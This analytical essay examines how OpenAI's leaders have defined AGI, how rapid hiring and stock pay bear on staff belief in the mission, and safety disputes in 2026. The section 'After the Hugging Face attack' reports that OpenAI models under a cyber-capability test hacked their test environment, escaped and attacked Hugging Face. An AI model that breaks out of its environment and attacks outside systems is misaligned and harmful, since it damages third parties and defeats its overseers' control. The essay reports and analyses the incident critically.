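He had been arguing against concentrated control since April, and Brockman had given Kantrowitz the fullest version of the argument. Brockman said one way to make AI safe is to let a single developer build it without competitive pressure and share it when it is ready, but he found this hard to accept because a secretive group would be making decisions for everyone. He preferred what OpenAI calls resilience, in which many companies build AI and society develops protections around it, as it developed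 wiring standards and inspections for electricity.

The comparison with electricity works for accidents that stay local. Faulty wiring can burn down a house, and inspectors learn from the fire. A deceptive superintelligence might leave no one able to learn from the failure. Widespread use of AI also doesn't mean widespread control over it. If a billion people each had a personal AGI running on the same OpenAI model, all of those AGIs could have the same hidden flaw, and OpenAI would still decide how to train the model.

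A company that can't be sure of building a single superintelligence also gives up fairly little by opposing one. But this position does depart from the old argument for building AGI first, which was based on the assumption that there would be a single winner.

### Conviction or marketing

By late 2026 OpenAI and its leaders had used AGI in at least five ways:

| What AGI meant | Who used it | How to check |
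|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | The Charter and, almost word for word, the 2019 Microsoft contract | Measure performance across many jobs |
| Can generate $100 billion in profits | A Microsoft agreement, as The Information reported it | Read the accounts |
| Does almost any intellectual task people do on a computer | Brockman, April 2026 | Test a broad sample of tasks |
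| A personal system for everyone on Earth | Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | They give no test |
| A "mission concept or spiritual concept" | Brockman, September 2026 | No test is possible |

One explanation is that the leaders became more convinced as their models improved, and found that AGI had no clear threshold. Brockman's statements fit this well, moving steadily from saying in 2019 that ideas were missing, to "70-80%", to saying that AGI had arrived. Forlini reports him as saying that it came in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had predicted. His standard for AGI also seems to have risen, since he would once have accepted weaker systems, whereas someone trying to sell the technology would have had every reason to keep the standard low.

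Within about eight months, Altman said that OpenAI had built AGIs, that it basically had, that it needed many more breakthroughs and that AGI was very near. Growing conviction doesn't explain that record. Even if there is no single moment when AGI arrives, OpenAI could still report what share of economically valuable work its models can do, so a blurry threshold doesn't explain the missing benchmark.

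Siegler prefers the simpler explanation that AGI has become a marketing term and Brockman used it as one. This explains the timing. Altman played the term down when GPT-5 disappointed people, and Brockman brought it back for a stronger model, when declaring AGI no longer had consequences for Microsoft.

The desire for publicity explains less well why OpenAI's leaders sometimes undermined their own hype. Altman denied a rumour that made his company look years ahead, said that AGI would matter less than people expected, and himself called AGI a marketing term. OpenAI also shut down its video generator, Sora, to concentrate computing power on the models that Brockman thinks lead to AGI. There was also a commercial case for the shutdown, but it is the kind of choice that someone who shared Brockman's view would make.

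The evidence that Brockman and Altman expect extremely capable AI soon is much stronger than the evidence that they mean anything definite by AGI. Brockman's belief seems steady, though he seems to define AGI loosely. Altman's use of the term depends more on the occasion, and he increasingly reserves his large claims for superintelligence. The outcome of his forecast for the end of 2026 won't settle much, because he predicted a system that OpenAI would call AGI, and OpenAI itself decides what to call AGI.

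## Mission and belief after mass hiring

Altman and Brockman have been at OpenAI since the beginning, but few of their current colleagues have been there for even three years. OpenAI had about 770 employees when the board fired Altman in November 2023. In *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, Fore (2026) put the number at roughly 4,000 in February 2026. In *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates*, Forlini (2026) put it at roughly 8,000 that October.

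Even if none of the 770 had left, they would make up less than 10% of today's staff. Many did leave, and if 15% went each year, about 470 would remain, or 6% of today's staff. The share who could have joined the "Feel the AGI" chant is smaller still, because that party took place eleven months before the firing.

OpenAI hired so quickly that newcomers soon became veterans. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined in May 2024 and over 3,000 a year later. By then he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that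 after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". He must have arrived around spring 2023, a few months after the chant.

| Date | Approximate staff | Largest possible share of the 8,000 in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 100 | 1% |
| November 2023 | 770 | 10% |
| May 2024 | 1,000 | 13% |
| Mid-2025 | 3,000 | 38% |
| February 2026 | 4,000 | 50% |

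At least half the staff in October 2026 had therefore joined since about February. OpenAI was also advertising 830 jobs, more than its entire workforce at the time of the firing.

OpenAI can hire quickly without weakening its staff's belief in AGI, because new employees may already hold it. In 2016, someone who expected AGI soon disagreed with most of the field and would have fit in at few places besides OpenAI. Many more people expect it now, including at rival companies, so a new engineer might believe in AGI as firmly as Sutskever did in 2017 without having learned it from anyone at OpenAI. But the belief would then distinguish OpenAI less from its competitors, and the company could no longer count on it to keep employees from leaving for one of them.

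### "AGI focus"

About a month before the firing, OpenAI rewrote the core values on its careers page, as Semafor reported at the time. The old list had six qualities: audacious, thoughtful, unpretentious, impact-driven, collaborative and growth-oriented. The new list began with "AGI focus", under which anything that didn't help build safe and beneficial AGI was out of scope. The other four values were intensity and scrappiness, scale, making something people love, and team spirit.

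The old list would have suited almost any technology company, but the new first value was much more specific to OpenAI. A candidate who thought AGI was nonsense would have known from it what they were joining. I suspect growth was part of the reason for the change. Fifty people who share an office and argue about AGI over lunch don't need to read the company's purpose on a careers page, but several hundred people hired to run a popular chatbot might.

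But like the Charter, the new value rules out very little. A salesperson who signs up a bank for ChatGPT brings in money for computing, which OpenAI says it needs to build AGI, so by that reasoning almost any profitable work is in scope. The value about making something people love also resembles the motto of Altman's old firm, Y Combinator, "Make something people want." OpenAI was asking new staff to care about both AGI and a good consumer product, without saying which should take priority if they conflicted.

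### The mission interview

In October 2026, three years after publishing the belief, OpenAI told Forlini that it was piloting a "mission interview", starting with its marketing and human resources teams. The interview is a separate conversation about how candidates would help make AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI wants to see how they think, including their judgment and how they weigh trade-offs.

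The interviewer comes from a team other than the one hiring. OpenAI is also setting up a programme to train and certify interested employees as interviewers. A representative said there is no "right" answer and that scepticism and disagreement are welcome.

A candidate can apparently tell a mission interviewer that AGI is decades away and still pass. The interview is quite different from tying pay to the Charter, which might have cost doubters money. It is also gentler than Sutskever's reported question about whether a candidate felt the AGI, which has a fairly obvious right answer.

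If OpenAI means what it says about scepticism, the interview tests whether people can reason about the mission, not whether they believe in it. An interviewer could ask what a marketing manager should do if a safety test goes badly a week before an announced launch. A candidate who doubts that AGI is near might give a better answer than an enthusiast who has memorised the Charter.

But OpenAI's stated welcome for scepticism is hard to verify. Interviewers volunteer for the training, and those who volunteer to assess candidates on the mission probably care about it more than average. They might sincerely see a candidate's doubts as weak judgment and mark the candidate down. OpenAI could check for this by comparing the pass rates of candidates who did and didn't express doubts, but it would first need to record the doubts.

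Amazon does something similar with its "bar raisers", interviewers from outside the hiring team who are trained to assess candidates against the company's leadership principles. An outsider is useful because a manager with a vacancy to fill is tempted to lower the standard. But Amazon's principles are mostly about how to work, and employees can follow them without having a view on the future of humanity.

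Anthropic's interviewers test whether a candidate wants the job for the mission or for the money, according to an Axios report that Forlini cites. OpenAI's description of its own interview doesn't mention money. Neither company can easily catch a liar, since a candidate can read the mission statement on its website and prepare a sincere-sounding answer.

The choice of marketing and human resources suggests that OpenAI had in mind the employees least likely to have joined because of AGI. Those two teams also have unusual influence over belief in AGI within the company, since one describes OpenAI to the public and the other helps choose who joins. The reason could also be more practical, such as human resources staff running the hiring process and finding it convenient to start with their own team. OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the mission to employees, eight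 months earlier.

### A laboratory with a sales force

Reporters noticed a difference between earlier and newer staff well before the company reached 8,000 employees. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, Goldman (2024) suggested in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that some of OpenAI's troubles came from a clash of cultures. Hundreds of people had joined since ChatGPT's release, often from product, sales and marketing. Earlier employees had come from AI research or safety to work on AGI at a noncommercial laboratory.

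This is plausible, but Goldman offers it only as a possibility and quotes no employee from either group describing such a clash. The article's main outside source is an industry analyst. The theory also doesn't fit the timing well, because Altman's 2019 email about "tribes" shows that researchers, safety staff and product-minded people were already at odds when OpenAI was small. Altman and Brockman, who pushed for products, were founders. The new hires probably made an existing disagreement more lopsided.

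French-Owen's account is better evidence for a gap between generations, because he worked at OpenAI and had no obvious quarrel with it. He compared the company to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, except that OpenAI had accidentally produced a hugely popular consumer app. In his account, people's goals and views varied with how long they had been there and where they worked. Those who had been there longest were more likely to see OpenAI as a research laboratory or a nonprofit working for good.

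However, he didn't find the newer company cynical. He thought it was more serious than outsiders might expect, partly because the goal of building AGI meant there was a lot to get right. He also thought everyone he met was trying to do the right thing.

He saw many people working on safety, but mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Some people studied what he called theoretical risks, such as an intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself) or AI systems that seek power, but he wrote that these risks weren't the focus.

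That is one engineer's impression of about a year spent mainly on products, and he could easily have missed research that OpenAI didn't publicise even internally. Still, it fits the closure of Superalignment in the month he joined. It also shows how someone can believe in the mission and rarely think about superintelligence. People who work on stopping a chatbot from encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves are making AI benefit people, and they can see why that matters without predicting when AGI will arrive.

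### Missionaries with stock options

Some early employees, such as Zaremba, turned down far higher pay to join OpenAI, which is part of the evidence that they believed in it. That argument doesn't apply to the typical employee now.

In 2025 OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee, the highest of any major technology start-up in recent history, according to figures from *The Wall Street Journal* that Fore reported. Google, the next highest, averaged about $250,000 in today's money around the time it went public. OpenAI's stock awards equaled about 46% of its revenue.

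Most staff probably received less than the average, since a few star researchers can raise it a lot. An anonymous post on Blind, a network where professionals compare pay, described an offer to a software engineer with six years of experience of $2.2 million in stock over four years, on top of a $385,000 salary. The stock comes to $550,000 a year, a little over a third of the 2025 average. These figures may not be typical or even true, but even an offer of that size would be enough to explain why someone took the job.

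OpenAI's leaders know that money and mission compete. When Meta tried to hire away OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2025, Altman complained to staff about "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", according to WIRED reporting quoted by Gizmodo. He wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to Windows Central. He also promised to revise pay, including for people Meta had not approached.

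A researcher can care deeply about the mission and still resent earning a fraction of what a former colleague makes at a rival company, so it would be unfair to call this hypocrisy. Pay may only need to be close enough to a rival's that staying doesn't feel foolish. But once OpenAI has matched the offers, outsiders can't tell from who stays which researchers believe in the mission and which are there for the money.

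Stock makes this harder still, because its value depends on OpenAI's success. Someone who expects the company to build AGI should be more willing to accept stock than someone who thinks AGI is hype, so willingness to accept it could be a sign of belief. But holding stock could also encourage belief. An employee with most of their wealth in a company that says it is building the most valuable technology in history has a reason to find that claim convincing, and a reason not to ask too often whether the company should slow down.

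The best evidence of belief would therefore come from employees who did something that could cost them money. The summer of 2026 provided some.

### After the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had attacked the company Hugging Face. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The models instead hacked the systems around the test, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face. The company reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but observers called the attack the first real case of a loss of control that researchers had worried about for years.

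A year earlier, French-Owen would presumably have considered a model escaping its test environment a more theoretical than practical risk, but after July it was as practical a risk as hate speech.

OpenAI staff don't seem to have taken the announcement as a boast about how frighteningly good the company's models were, though some commentators did. The Information published *Why OpenAI’s Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees* two days after the disclosure. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes Roon, an OpenAI researcher with a large following on Twitter, as seeming spooked too. Altman said it was the first safety incident he had felt viscerally, according to Huxiu's Chinese article *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Sutskever had wanted his colleagues to feel the AGI, and some of them may have felt it then, though in a more fearful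 mood than at a holiday party.

In a statement to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the attack unprecedented and "an important moment for AI safety". It promised a thorough review with outside advisers and a public technical report, and asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident. In August it said it would require stronger evidence that its models were behaving as intended throughout training, a change that Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed as "a very good admission".

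A week after the disclosure, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition to the US government. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together if necessary.

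The petition eventually had 1,171 signatures. About a third of them, 394, came from OpenAI employees, according to three former members of the company's safety staff. OpenAI had between 4,000 and 8,000 employees in July, so about 5% to 10% of them signed.

The 394 employees who signed the petition are more than seven times as many people as OpenAI employed in July 2017, when Sutskever was forecasting AGI within a few years. They are a far smaller share of the staff than the 97% who signed the letter to bring Altman back. But the two documents asked for very different things, and nobody at OpenAI stood to lose a job or a share sale if the petition failed. Someone in sales might also agree with every word and not think it was their place to sign. The number of people at OpenAI who take very fast AI progress seriously is therefore at least 394.

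Signing also did not defy OpenAI's leadership. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, both signed. Huxiu reported that the company itself had said in a public post that the world might one day have to control the pace of AI, and that OpenAI wanted to help develop ways to do so. An employee who followed the chief scientist's example took little risk. If governments did use such tools, OpenAI's growth and stock price might suffer, but in July this was a distant possibility.

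The personal comments are more revealing than the count. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Another OpenAI signer, Micah Carroll, feared that safety measures wouldn't keep up as each new model made the consequences of misuse and misalignment more serious. Both comments express the ideas of the early safety staff without relying on the word AGI. The petition mentions neither the Charter nor OpenAI's mission, perhaps because it needed signatures from employees of rival companies.

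The Hugging Face attack explains only part of this. Collecting more than a thousand verified signatures from competing companies within a week would be fast, so the organisers had probably started before the disclosure. The attack may have persuaded some people to sign, and it certainly made the petition more newsworthy.

### Warnings before the attack

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the employees say that OpenAI added no security measures.

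Reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than most stories about OpenAI's culture. It doesn't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, and a company with thousands of employees receives many warnings that come to nothing. But the executives' reason is telling because, as the *Times* describes it, they were concerned about the release schedule rather than the build-first argument that a delay would let a less careful rival reach AGI first. Leike had complained about much the same thing in 2024, when OpenAI was perhaps an eighth of its present size.

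Robinson made a broader criticism when he resigned. OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its protections, an approach it calls iterative deployment. He argued that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

A decent defence of iterative deployment is that nobody can foresee every problem, and small early failures teach lessons that prevent bigger ones later. Brockman made roughly this argument about electricity. Robinson, who had spent years writing the reports on what could go wrong, would presumably reply that the approach only works while the failures stay small.

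### Three fired researchers and the mission

The clearest appeal to the mission in 2026 came from Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety staff whom OpenAI had just fired. On 8 October they published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the mission had "been central to our lives" and urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to it.

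None of the three was an OpenAI veteran. Wang had been an intern in 2019 but only returned in 2025. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Balesni helped to found Apollo Research, a group that studies misaligned AI, in 2023. Their example shows that people who arrived after the rituals could care about the mission as much as those who had chanted. But all three had worked on AI safety before they joined, so they probably brought most of the belief with them. Their example is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI can pass that belief on to new staff without a safety background, such as accountants.

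The three former employees ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which staff had posted in November 2023 to get Altman back. They used it to argue that the company should let safety researchers speak freely.

Korbak and Wang disagree with OpenAI about why they lost their jobs. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Wang says the stated reason for her firing was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT staff to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

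OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct. It called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI didn't publish the details, so there is no good way to judge who is right, and both sides may be sincere.

OpenAI's response concerned trust and procedure. It did not argue that the three had misunderstood the mission, and it did not need to, since an employee can be devoted to the mission and still mishandle confidential documents. Devotion may even make this more likely, because a rule about which slide to share can seem minor to someone who believes the fate of the world depends on outside experts understanding what went wrong.

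The company's size may also be part of the trouble. In a laboratory of a hundred people, a researcher can ask the chief scientist in the corridor whether it is all right to show something to an outside group. Korbak and colleagues described something similar, writing that Balesni checked with his managers, removed sensitive details and understood that senior people supported his work, while the policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still taking shape. They complained that conduct which was normal one month could get people fired the next. They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A company of 8,000 can't rely on informal understandings between people who believe in its mission, and the three seem to agree with the people who fired them at least on this point.

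### The argument with Brockman

Staff had more success against Brockman in an argument about politics, according to the headline of Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Lovely's account, which draws on internal Slack messages, begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed for employees a blog post on OpenAI's views about AI policy and politics.

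The episode shows that OpenAI's staff could still push back against a founder after the company had grown to several thousand people. It is weaker evidence that they believed in AGI, because employees at large technology companies have won political arguments without any such belief. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it.

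By contrast, the two employees who warned about monitoring emailed executives and got nowhere. An argument on Slack is harder for a leader to ignore because colleagues can watch and join in. The stakes for the company also differed, since changing a political position needn't delay a model.

### No second vote

OpenAI has published no staff survey comparable to the vote Hao reported in February 2020, and no reporter seems to have obtained one. The petition, the letters and the Slack messages all come from people who chose to speak up, so they leave out the views of thousands of others, including most of those who joined in 2026.

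A new vote would need to report results separately for research and sales staff, and for people who joined before and after ChatGPT, because an overall average could hide wide gaps between these groups. It would also need a new question, since the company's president now thinks AGI has already arrived.
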